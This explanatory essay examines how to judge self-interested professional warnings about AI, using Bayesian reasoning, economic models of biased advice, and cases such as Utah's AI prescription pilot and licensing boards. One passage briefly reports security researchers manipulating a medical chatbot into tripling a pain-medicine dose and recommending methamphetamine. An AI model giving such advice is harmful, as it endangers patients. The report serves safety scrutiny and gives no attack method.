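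## How can a self-interested claim be told from a valid one?

When a medical society warns about a chatbot without giving evidence or an argument, its financial interest is a good reason to trust the warning less. If the society makes an argument that anyone can follow, its interest doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. If it cites figures, its interest is a reason to check them but not to dismiss them. Most public warnings about AI mix unsupported assertions, arguments and figures, so it helps to separate these before asking who gains.

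### Testimony, arguments and data

Suppose a pharmacists' association warns that a chatbot is unsafe for people who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. If the association reports only that its members are worried, it is offering testimony, and listeners have to decide how far to trust pharmacists. If it explains that some antibiotics make warfarin's effect dangerously strong and that the chatbot never asks about antibiotics, it is giving an argument. Anyone can check what the chatbot asks by using it, and the result doesn't depend on the pharmacists' income.

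Dismissing an argument because of who gains from it is a mistake that logicians call the circumstantial ad hominem. English courts did something similar until 1843, when they still refused to hear most witnesses with a financial interest in the outcome of a case. Reformers such as Jeremy Bentham objected that this excluded people who knew a great deal about the facts. Courts now let interested witnesses testify, let the other side question them about their interest, and leave the judge or jury to decide how much to believe.

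Data need more care, because an interest can affect which data the public sees. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 conversations. A professional body that tries 3,000 conversations has a 95% chance of finding at least one such answer, and can then publish a genuine transcript of it. It would almost certainly find one if the chatbot failed ten times as often. The transcript proves that the failure can happen, but readers can hardly tell from it whether the failure is rare or common unless the body also reports how many conversations it tried. The same problem arises when a company publishes the one conversation in which its chatbot saved somebody's life.

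Good motives don't make a claim valid, either. In the chiropractors' lawsuit, the judge accepted that the AMA cared mainly about patients but still found that its concern had not been reasonable throughout the boycott.

### How far a warning should move an estimate

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how strongly a biased warning supports a claim. That strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real profession.

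Suppose you initially think there is a 30% chance that a new AI system does serious harm. The profession it competes with would warn about it 95% of the time if the harm were real and 70% of the time if it were not. The second figure can be high without anyone lying, because people who fear for their work can sincerely see danger in ambiguous signs.

Among 1,000 such systems, 300 would be harmful, and the profession would warn about 285 of them. It would also warn about 490 of the 700 harmless ones. Only 285 of its 775 warnings would be right, so a warning should raise the estimated chance of harm from 30% to about 37%. The table gives the same calculation for a body with no stake in the result and for a profession that approves of its own rival.

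| What you hear | Chance if the harm is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The profession warns | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 37% |
| A disinterested body warns | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% |
| The profession endorses the system | 5% | 30% | 0.17 | 7% |

The disinterested body misses more real harms than the profession does, but its warning is much stronger evidence of harm than the profession's because it raises fewer false alarms. The profession's endorsement is strong evidence that the system is safe, because it goes against the profession's interest and would be very unlikely if the system were dangerous.

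An accusation of bias can give you a reason to disregard a warning, but it usually doesn't give you a reason to think the system is safer than you thought before the warning. If the profession would warn about every rival, dangerous or not, the likelihood ratio is 1 and your estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous stays at 30%. To lower it, the accuser would have to show that the profession is more likely to warn about safe systems than about dangerous ones. This could be true, since a rival that works well takes more customers than one that doesn't, but the accuser would need evidence for it.

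The estimate also depends heavily on how often the profession raises false alarms. If it warned about 40% of harmless systems instead of 70%, its warning would raise your estimate to 50%. Someone who calls a profession biased could therefore make the accusation much more useful by checking which rivals it warned about before and whether they proved harmful. The studies of midwives and nurses suggested near-even odds of any measurable hazard after a warning. This example concerns serious harm, so its original estimates before and after the warning are lower.

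### Ten associations with the same interest

The American College of Physicians, which has 163,000 members, supported the Utah medical board after it objected to the state's prescription pilot. This support is weaker evidence for the objection than it seems, because it comes from other doctors.

If ten associations each warned with the probabilities above, and each made its mistakes independently, the ten warnings would raise your estimate from 30% to 90%. But the main reason for a false alarm in this example is the AI's threat to the profession's income, which affects all ten associations at once. If they would all warn about the same harmless systems together, ten warnings provide no more evidence than one, and your estimate should stay at 37%.

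Real associations fall somewhere in between. A society of kidney specialists would add some evidence to a general warning from family doctors if it found problems among its own patients, but almost none if it only signed the family doctors' letter. An association's refusal to sign may be more informative than a tenth signature. The same reasoning applies when ten AI companies, or ten of their investors, say that fears about a product are exaggerated.

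### Three economic models of biased advice

Economists have studied what a listener can learn from someone who wants to influence a decision. Their models show how much information can get through even when everyone says whatever serves them best.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make at no expense and the listener can't check. For example, a profession might know how dangerous an AI system is on a scale from 0 to 100, while a legislator thinks every level is equally likely. The legislator wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger warrants, but the profession wants it 10 points stricter. If the legislator believed exact figures, a profession that knew the danger was 40 would report 50. The legislator would learn to subtract 10, the profession would start adding 20, and soon the legislator couldn't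 infer the danger from an exact figure.

Vague messages can still be credible. Suppose the profession reports only "low" for dangers below 30 and "high" for anything above. The legislator then sets the strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. A profession that knows the danger is 20 wants a rule of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully reports "low". One that knows the danger is 50 wants a rule of 60, so it truthfully reports "high".

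The word "high" covers 70 points of the scale and "low" covers only 30, so the legislator learns less from this profession's alarm than from its reassurance, as in the Bayesian example. If the profession wanted a rule only 5 points stricter, it could credibly distinguish three levels of danger. If it wanted one 25 or more points stricter, nothing it said could help the legislator. More generally, Crawford and Sobel found that communication can be more informative when the two sides' goals are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can tell a listener everything if their interests are the same, and nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed.

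Doctors and patients want many of the same things, so a medical society's general view that an AI system is risky is probably somewhat informative. The society's exact estimate of the risk deserves much less trust unless others can check it.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) includes a case in which a seller can withhold information about a product but can't lie about it. Milgrom found that buyers in this case assume anything withheld is unfavourable.

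Suppose a company has tested its medical chatbot, and everyone knows the score is equally likely to be 60, 70, 80 or 90. If companies kept quiet whatever the score, customers would assume the average, 75, so a company that scored 80 or 90 would publish. Customers would then take silence to mean 60 or 70, so a company that scored 70 would publish to avoid looking worse. That leaves only a company that scored 60 keeping quiet, so customers can read silence as 60.

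This stops working when customers don't know whether a test took place. If half of all companies never ran one, most of the silent companies have no score to withhold, and the silent companies would average about 72 if all were tested. A company that scored 60 or 70 then does better by staying silent. Professional bodies can benefit from silence in the same way. A medical society that has never published how often its members renew a prescription wrongly may have bad figures or none.

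*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places these two kinds of model at opposite ends of a range, from cheap talk, where people can lie freely, to models like Milgrom's, where they can't lie at all. Most public claims about AI fall in between, because an exaggeration may lead to a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. A claim is more believable when the speaker would lose a lot by making it falsely. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic, the company in Utah's pilot, has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI. An insurer that expected many injuries would charge a great deal for such a policy or refuse to sell it. The policy is therefore better evidence of safety than a boast, though how much better depends on the premium and the limit on payouts.

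*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to want biased parties in the argument. Suppose a state hires one investigator to look for both the dangers and the benefits of an AI system, and can base the investigator's reward only on the state's final decision. It might pay a bonus whenever the report leads to a change in the rules. An investigator who has found a danger then has no reason to look for an equally large benefit, because finding one would persuade the state to leave the rules alone.

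The state learns more from two advocates with opposing interests than from one, provided that the person who decides has no stake and hears both sides. A doctors' group that gains from stricter rules will look hard for dangers, while a company that gains from looser rules will look hard for benefits. Each may hide evidence that hurts its case, but the other has a reason to find that evidence.

But adding advocates doesn't always help. Gentzkow and Kamenica showed that more competition between persuaders is guaranteed to reveal more information only if, roughly, each of them can add any further evidence that all of them together could have produced. Doctors can dispute an AI company's error rate, for example, but they can't correct it if only the company has the records. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found that a listener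 can even end up worse off with more advocates when disclosing checkable evidence costs money, because each advocate may leave the expense to the others.

Some people also have no advocate. A patient who would otherwise go without a prescription has a large stake in Utah's pilot, but the medical board and Doctronic represent that patient only when doing so serves their own interests.

### Seven questions to ask

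A reader who can't wait for better data can ask some practical questions about a claim. Each question can mislead, so a reader who gets a bad answer should check further before rejecting the claim.

**Is the claim specific enough to be wrong?** When Doctronic cited its 99.2% match with clinicians, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that "accuracy claims do not replace clinical judgment", according to Fortune (2026). No test result could contradict that. If he had predicted that the AI would miss more kidney problems than doctors do among patients over 70, researchers could have checked whether he was right.

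People who notice a new danger early have rarely measured it, though, so a vague warning may be the best they can give. A precise claim can also be irrelevant, as Doctronic's urgent-care figure is to questions about prescription renewals.

**Do human practitioners face the same standard?** Whyte also argued that even a small error rate can cause harm at scale. That is true of doctors as well, because a 1% error rate in a million renewals means 10,000 errors whoever makes them. Schools have sometimes adopted new methods without demanding proof. Education Week's *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (2026) mentions teachers' frustration at having been widely trained in "whole language", an approach to teaching reading that research has since discredited.

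A stricter standard for AI may still be justified, for example because an AI system can repeat the same mistake with every patient, but anyone who wants one should explain why.

**Does the remedy fit the harm, or does it only exclude a rival?** Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* reports that the official memo for S7263 quoted psychologists' warnings about chatbots that pose as therapists. But the original bill restricted chatbots' advice in law, architecture and many other fields, where those warnings were not evidence of harm. The law firm suggested that the bill might do more to create lawsuits than to prevent unlicensed practice.

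Therapy chatbots could be as dangerous as the memo implied even though its remedy is bad. Broad rules are also sometimes the only ones officials can enforce. Speed limits, for example, apply to excellent drivers because the police can't test everyone's reflexes.

**Is there a less restrictive alternative?** If a milder rule would prevent the same harm, anyone who insists on the stricter one should explain what the extra restriction achieves. The Business Council of New York State asked legislators to consider a milder rule for S7263, which would protect companies from liability if their chatbots identified themselves as AI, did not claim to hold a licence and told users to consult a professional for definitive advice.

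That proposal shows how this question can fail. A company could meet all three conditions with two sentences of standard text, and its chatbot could still give a tenant disastrous advice. An alternative counts only if it works in practice, and businesses have as much reason to propose a weak one as professions have to reject a good one.

**Do parties with different interests agree?** Businesses and the bar's AI committee disagreed about how far S7263 should go, but both wanted to stop chatbots from impersonating professionals. Their interests bias them in different directions, so they are unlikely to have made the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI company would admit to a serious harm 30% of the time if the harm were real and 5% of the time if it were not. If the profession's warning has already raised your estimate of the probability that the harm is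 real to 37%, the company's admission should raise it to about 78%.

However, an ally's agreement adds little evidence if the ally simply believed the profession. Allies can also want the same rule for unrelated reasons, as the Baptists and bootleggers did. And sometimes nobody outside a profession knows enough to judge its claim.

**Does the position change when the profession is paid?** Suppose eye doctors call a program that reads retinal photographs unsafe, then drop their objection once Medicare offers them $40 to review each result. Their safety warning then looks weaker. But the review might catch the program's mistakes, which can be checked by measuring how often a reviewing doctor changes the result.

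When the American Federation of Teachers accepted AI companies' money for its training academy in summer 2025, it wanted a "seat at the table" with them, according to *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026). Less than a year later it was calling for strict limits on pupils' use of AI, and its delegates voted for that plan in July 2026. The money evidently didn't buy the union's silence, but that doesn't show that its position is correct, since its members may have other interests in limiting AI that matter more to them than the academy.

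One test is to ask what evidence would change the claimant's position. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026) argues for keeping AI out of public education until people "fully understand its risks and dangers". Nobody fully understands the risks of anything used in schools, so this condition would never be met. The union's campaign toolkit lists job security among the things it is fighting to protect, a few lines before it turns to pupils' health. The union's openness about both is welcome, but a reader can't tell whether good results for pupils would end its opposition.

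Even a party that names a condition can choose one that would take twenty years to test, or invent another when AI meets the first. Some objections also don't depend on data. For example, a parent may think a child should learn from an adult who knows them, whatever the effect on test scores. This view is legitimate as long as nobody presents it as a finding about safety.

### The questions applied to four claims

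The table applies these questions to the Utah medical board's letter, the original text of S7263, a teachers' union's call for a moratorium and an AI company's claim about its product.

The teachers' claim comes from *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026), a CalMatters opinion article by Jeff Freitas, president of the California Federation of Teachers. His union wants the governor to keep AI out of classrooms until the state passes a law that gives teachers a say, trains them, protects privacy and prohibits AI from replacing them. The company's claim comes from Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, who has argued that its AI is "actually better than doctors" for this work, according to Medical Economics.

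For Doctronic, the question about alternatives runs the other way, and asks whether patients could get the same benefit with more protection.

| Question | Utah board's letter | Original S7263 | California teachers' moratorium | Doctronic's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific enough to be wrong? | Partly: researchers could count patients left on outdated drugs | Partly: the memo described harm from therapy chatbots only | Barely: AI "could affect" how pupils' brains work | Partly: "better" needs a measure |
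| Same standard for people? | No: many ordinary refills get no fresh assessment | Same as for unlicensed people, stricter than for lawyers | No: schools adopt other methods without such a law | No: it compares the AI with a rushed visit |
| Does the remedy fit? | Poorly at first, when doctors checked every renewal | No: it restricted honest advice too | Partly: training and privacy rules fit, job protection is separate | Partly: the claim supports a trial, not an end to checks |
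| A milder or safer alternative? | Yes: checks that shrink only after good results | Yes: a ban on impersonation | Yes: enforceable privacy terms and supervised trials | Yes: the AI gathers facts and a clinician approves |
| Do others agree? | Partly: a consumer group does, two health systems don't seem to | Only on impersonation | Many parents do | Officials allowed a trial but endorse no product |
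| Does payment change it? | Unknown: doctors often renew without pay | Unknown | Unknown here, but the national union grew stricter | The company is always paid |
| What would change its mind? | It asked for discussion and named no result | Nothing: tested systems got no exemption | A new law, whatever the research finds | It named no result |

These questions are more useful for finding what each party left out than for scoring their claims. Adding up the good answers would be a mistake because the questions overlap and one strong piece of evidence can outweigh several poor answers.

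The Utah Medical Licensing Board cited no data for its warning, so the case for it depends heavily on what others have found. A few weeks before the board wrote, security researchers tricked the system behind the refill service into tripling a patient's dose of pain medicine and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The researchers said flaws remained after they reported them to Doctronic. They gain attention by finding such flaws, but they don't earn money from keeping prescriptions with doctors.

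The researchers tested the company's public chatbot, which lacks some of the safeguards in Utah's version. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that an outside report had found potential weaknesses, but judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The researchers showed that a dishonest user could manipulate the AI, whereas the board feared that it would overlook a problem in an honest patient. Both are reasons for caution, but the researchers' finding doesn't confirm the board's fear.

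*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large employers of doctors, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment, and that the state now has pilots with four companies. Hospitals save money if renewals take less of their doctors' time, so their participation is no more disinterested than the board's letter. They would also have to treat many of the patients harmed by a bad renewal, which gives them some reason to be careful.

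Doctronic's claim has a problem unrelated to the company's motives. Its AI agreed with clinicians in 99.2% of 500 cases, so even if it was right whenever they differed, it chose a better treatment in at most four. In a test of agreement, an answer better than the doctor's counts as a failure. Oskowitz may be right that the AI asks more thorough questions than a hurried doctor, but showing this would require counting the problems each finds in the same patients.

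The original S7263 looks bad on most of the questions, including the one about human practitioners. Its critics mostly missed that it would have held companies to a stricter standard than lawyers usually face. A client can usually recover damages from a lawyer only by showing that the lawyer was careless, but under the original bill a company could owe damages for reserved advice however carefully it had tested its chatbot.

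Freitas writes in his article that the AI in California's classrooms nearly doubled in computing power over the summer, but he links to a post from the UK's AI Security Institute on how fast AI's cyber capability is advancing. Hacking ability is different from computing power, and neither measures how using a chatbot for homework affects a child. The error doesn't make his concern about privacy less reasonable, and a law could address that concern without waiting for research on learning.

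His national union's proposal does better on the question about data. Weingarten called for an independent research consortium to study how AI and screens affect pupils, without funding from the industries that sell these products. Teachers' unions also have an interest in the results, so they should not fund it either. If the consortium announced its main measures in advance, the union could say, before seeing any results, which ones would lead it to accept AI in elementary schools.

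The Utah board and Doctronic could do the same before the results of the state's independent review come out. The board could state how low the rate of missed problems must be for it to accept renewals without a doctor, and Doctronic could state how high the rate must be for it to accept a requirement that a doctor approve every renewal. If both figures were close to the rate at which doctors miss such problems today, the two sides would have little left to dispute except how many problems were missed.

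## Who should decide when a profession's warning justifies a restriction?

Dentists know far better than legislators what bleach can do to gums, but they also earn more if the law lets only dentists apply it. Teeth-whitening shops that charge less benefit if legislators think the danger is small. Doctors and the makers of medical chatbots have much the same conflict of interest. In the United States, a licensing board made up mainly of the profession's own members often decides whose account to act on.

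### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

Dentists in North Carolina started whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003, non-dentists were doing it for less, some at kiosks in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners, mostly about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by the state's dentists. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during the dispute had earned substantial fees from whitening.

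In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court described how the board acted against non-dentists who whitened teeth. A dentist led the investigation, and the board's hygienist and consumer members took no part. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists and manufacturers of whitening products to stop, often warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It also advised mall operators to consider expelling whitening kiosks. The non-dentists stopped offering the service, although no state law defined teeth whitening as dentistry. The board could have made a formal rule, which an independent commission would have reviewed, or asked a judge for an injunction, but it sent letters instead.

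In 2010, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against a state dental board over teeth whitening by non-dentists. The board argued that it was protecting the public, but the FTC cited "a wealth of evidence" that the practice was safe. The Supreme Court then had to decide whether the board, as a state agency, was exempt from antitrust law.

The Court ruled 6–3 that the board was not exempt from antitrust law. A board controlled by people who work in the occupation it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor can't work in that market, must review the substance of the board's decision as well as the procedure, and must be able to veto or change the decision. Having that power without using it isn't enough.

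Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the ruling did not question anyone's good faith. Professional ethics can blend with private motives in ways that even the people involved find hard to see, so the Court considered who controlled the board rather than its members' motives. Judges using this approach don't have to investigate motive, which took up much of the chiropractors' lawsuit.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, pointed out that a dental board staffed with accountants would have less of a conflict of interest but would know little about teeth. He also asked why the Court looked only at members' jobs, when an industry can capture a regulator in many other ways. Both are fair points. The ruling also fails to require evidence that a restriction is needed. It only makes a state official take responsibility for the restriction, so a supervisor can satisfy it by approving a pointless ban.

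### What the states did afterwards

Some states added a supervisor without otherwise changing their boards. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, Maryland, Mississippi, Montana, Ohio and Tennessee had passed supervision laws by 2017. In Mississippi, the governor, secretary of state and attorney general review boards' new rules, and boards are supposed to use the least restrictive kind of regulation. In Montana, the labour commissioner can reject board actions that may restrain competition, but the law presumes approval if the commissioner doesn't reply within 30 days. Approval by default comes close to leaving a supervisory power unused, which the Supreme Court had called inadequate.

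The association also describes a dispute between two North Carolina boards over dry needling, in which a therapist inserts thin needles to relieve pain. The physical therapy board decided that physical therapists could do it. The acupuncture board announced that those who did were endangering the public and practising acupuncture illegally. Each board's view of the danger matched its profession's financial interests, so neither was a good choice to settle the dispute.

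The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guardians or Gatekeepers?* examined dental boards ten years after the ruling. Practitioners held about 85% of the seats on average, and no state had changed its law to reduce their share. Texas had cut its public seats from five to two. Eight states required the governor to choose board members from a dental association's list.

The foundation, which sues governments to loosen regulation, goes too far in describing almost all dental boards as "in violation" of the Court's standards. The ruling allows practitioners to run a board, but the board loses its exemption from antitrust law if nobody supervises it. Counting seats also can't show whether a supervisor has stopped any bad rules.

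### Allensworth's case against the boards

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, the law professor who watched Tennessee's alarm board, spent four years studying the state's licensing system and interviewed more than 180 people across 28 professions. In *The Licensing Racket* (2025), she argues that boards keep too many people out of professions and do too little to discipline dangerous members.

Freakonomics Radio reported that the alarm board was ten times more likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work than on one about quality or safety. Licensed competitors usually filed the complaints about unlicensed work. At the first board meeting Allensworth attended, a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with 11 patients got his licence back. She heard board members defend leniency by saying any doctor was better than none, but doctors rejected that argument when it favoured nurse practitioners.

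Allensworth told the Hoover Institution (2026) that board members talked mainly about status and esteem, and that they sympathised with colleagues who had gone wrong. She doesn't think they calculate their own financial gain. Her observations come from one state, but they suggest that a board's vote on a rival can be biased even when every member is honest.

She would abolish licences for work such as cutting hair and use inspections to deal with any real hazard, as cities do with restaurants. She would keep licences for dangerous work that takes judgment that can't be reduced to a set of steps, such as diagnosing cancer. For those professions, she suggests two ways to organise licensing. A full-time state official could make the decisions with advice from a board, or the board could make them, with practitioners holding a minority of the seats and people such as patient advocates and academics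 holding the rest.

AI complicates her test for when a licence is needed. A chatbot can do work that nobody can write down as steps, but a state can try the chatbot on thousands of cases before it advises a patient, which isn't possible with a newly qualified doctor. The need for judgment is therefore a weaker reason to exclude a chatbot than to exclude an untrained person, provided the trials resemble real use.

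Allensworth's model for reform is British medicine, where doctors don't dominate the bodies that regulate and discipline them. In *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, Allensworth and Gallagher (2025) compared disciplinary cases in Britain with those in an American state and concluded that British outcomes were "more appropriately harsh". Allensworth told Freakonomics Radio that differences between the two health systems make it hard to attribute the harsher outcomes to the disciplinary process alone. Harsher discipline also doesn't show that a mixed panel would judge a competitor's safety better. American evidence on this is scarce because Rhode Island has the country's only medical board without a medical majority.

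Professional bodies defend their boards in more general terms. ARPL (2026), a coalition that includes engineers, architects and accountants, argues that their work affects whole communities. For example, thousands of people cross a bridge each day. NASBA, the association of state accountancy boards, adds in *Responsible Professional Licensing Protects the Public* (2025) that licensing depends on qualified boards to oversee it.

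The bridge is a good reason to license engineers, but not to let engineers control the board. Allensworth would probably accept that licensing them is justified. The coalition had made a better argument in ARPL (2020), that licensing is best shaped by people with "first-hand knowledge" of the profession. An outsider may well not know which mistakes are dangerous. But judges without medical training decide malpractice cases after hearing doctors testify, and a regulator could use doctors' expertise in the same way.

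### Other ways to decide

Governments already use several arrangements that give practitioners less control. The table shows who decides in each, what evidence they need, and whose interests could dominate the process.

| Arrangement | Who judges | Evidence required | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board with more public members | Practitioners and outsiders | Whatever the board asks for | The profession, if outsiders defer to it |
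| Independent regulator of lawyers | Bodies with non-lawyer majorities | The firm's plans, safeguards and insurance | Lawyers who fund it, or firms it wants to encourage |
| Regulatory sandbox | A state office or court | Results from a supervised trial | Companies the state hopes to attract |
| Product approval | A health regulator | Tests before sale, sometimes a trial | Manufacturers, who pay fees to the regulator |
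| Developer liability | Judges and juries | Proof of harm and its cause, often of carelessness too | Whichever side can afford a longer lawsuit |

Adding public members to a board achieves little if they are untrained volunteers. Allensworth found that American boards typically have one to three public members, who often haven't read the laws they apply. Paying and training them, as Britain does, would make it easier for them to disagree with the experts on the board.

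England and Wales went further with lawyers. The Legal Services Act 2007 created the Legal Services Board, which has a majority of non-lawyers, to oversee the bodies that regulate each branch of the profession. One of these, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, also has a majority of non-lawyers on its board. In 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, which it called the first law firm to provide services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, and charged £2 for a polite reminder letter at launch.

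The regulator approved Garfield.Law's service with specific limits. The system needs the client's approval for each step and can't suggest case law, which avoids most of the risk of invented citations. Named solicitors answer for the firm's work, and the firm must carry insurance. The firm's co-founder Philip Young, a lawyer, planned to check every output at first and later only a sample. These limits are less restrictive than a ban on legal advice from machines, but the regulator relied on safeguards rather than on outcomes from real cases. The people who receive letters demanding payment also need protection, since some may not owe the money and can't afford a lawyer.

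An independent regulator can still be incompetent. The law firm Axiom Ince collapsed in 2023 with more than £60 million of clients' money missing. A 2024 review for the Legal Services Board found that the Solicitors Regulation Authority had not acted adequately before the collapse.

A regulatory sandbox can give a regulator evidence on outcomes that it lacks when it first approves a service. The value of that evidence depends on who collects the data (the company itself, in Utah's prescription pilot) and on having a basis for comparison, which Utah's legal-services sandbox lacked. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) suggests that Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which also have sandboxes, could have disputes over authority like the one between Utah's medical board and its AI office.

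Companies can gain from a sandbox before they have produced any results. Cornelli and colleagues (2020) found that firms accepted into Britain's sandbox for financial companies raised about 15% more capital afterwards. A state office that wants to attract such companies has a reason to admit weak ones and report success, so an independent body should publish the results, including the failures.

Product approval requires evidence before the public uses a system. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed an AI system to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) had tested it on 900 patients in ordinary clinics. They decided before seeing the results that the system had to detect at least 85% of people with the disease and correctly clear at least 82.5% of those without it. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. Michael Abràmoff founded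 the company that made the system, but setting the pass mark in advance and having an outside centre grade the images limited how much his interest could affect the result.

Most AI devices face an easier test, since a maker can usually get approval by showing that its product is similar to one already on sale. General-purpose chatbots mostly avoid the process because their makers don't sell them as medical devices.

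Liability doesn't require anyone to predict a harm, but a court can't act until someone has been hurt. New European Union rules will apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 and explicitly cover software. People injured by a defective product won't have to prove that its maker was careless. But the rules don't cover purely financial losses, so they won't help someone who loses a lawsuit after following bad advice. Liability also works badly for small losses. If a chatbot costs 10,000 people $200 each, the total is $2 million, but hardly any of them will find it worth hiring a lawyer.

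### Leaving it to the professions

The European Economic and Social Committee's *Interdependences between AI applications and liberal professions services* (2026) recommends a larger role for the liberal professions, which include doctors, lawyers, architects and accountants. The committee wants their professional bodies to "take the lead in AI governance", develop AI strategies and update their codes of conduct. It advises European Union institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, and approved this opinion by 98 votes to none.

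Professions are well placed to do some of this because they can change their codes of conduct faster than a parliament can change a law, and they know the details, such as what a lawyer can put into a chatbot without betraying a client's confidence. The opinion also places a burden on professionals by giving them the main responsibility for decisions they make with AI, while holding developers liable for unsafe products.

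But a professional code binds only members, and many people now use chatbots without involving a professional. The opinion also starts from the principle that AI must complement professionals and not replace them. It calls for sandboxes, but a sandbox bound by that principle could not test whether AI can safely do a task alone. It also raises the question of whether AI start-ups that enter the professions' areas of work should be regulated by law or classified as professionals. If professional bodies wrote the resulting rules, they would be regulating their own competitors, and a professional code of ethics has restricted competition before, in the American engineers' ban on comparing prices.

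It would be better for professional bodies to govern how their own members use AI, and for someone else to decide which AI tools the public can use without a professional.

### Rules that expire or loosen

Whoever decides will often have to act before there is good evidence, so the restriction should be easy to change later. One way is to give it an end date, so that the profession has to justify it again with newer evidence if legislators are to renew it. But legislators may simply renew it. Thornton and Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had removed a licence requirement, although many states had adopted regular reviews of their licensing rules. For AI, the end date would have to come soon because the systems change quickly.

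A rule can instead loosen when a company meets a stated safety standard, but choosing the number for that standard is harder than it looks. Suppose a state requires a doctor to approve every AI prescription renewal until it is 95% confident that the AI alone would cause serious harm less than once in 1,000 renewals. The state could examine 3,000 renewals and drop the requirement if none was seriously harmful. But an AI that causes serious harm once in 2,000 renewals, half the rule's limit, would pass this test only 22% of the time.

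With 20,000 renewals, the state could accept up to 12 harmful ones and be just as confident, and the same AI would pass about 79% of the time. If each review costs $5, checking all 20,000 would cost $100,000, which a company or a state could easily afford. A profession could therefore support an evidence-based rule in public while asking for a test so small and strict that even a safe system would usually fail. A company could instead ask for an easier test, in which the state counts how often doctors agree with the AI, since agreement is easier to achieve than preventing harm.

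The number should depend on how often doctors make the same mistake, which in many cases nobody has measured. Even when that rate is known, matching doctors may be too strict a standard if many patients would otherwise go without their medicine. How much extra risk to accept for wider access is a question about values, so elected officials or a regulator who answers to them should decide it after hearing from doctors, companies and patients.

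Independent reviewers would also have to judge how many patients would have been harmed without the doctor's check, because few get hurt while doctors are stopping bad renewals. A new version of the AI might behave differently, so it should at least be tested on the old cases before it treats anyone. If serious harms later rise above the limit, the doctor's check should return automatically, because by then the company will have customers to lose and a strong incentive to argue for a delay.
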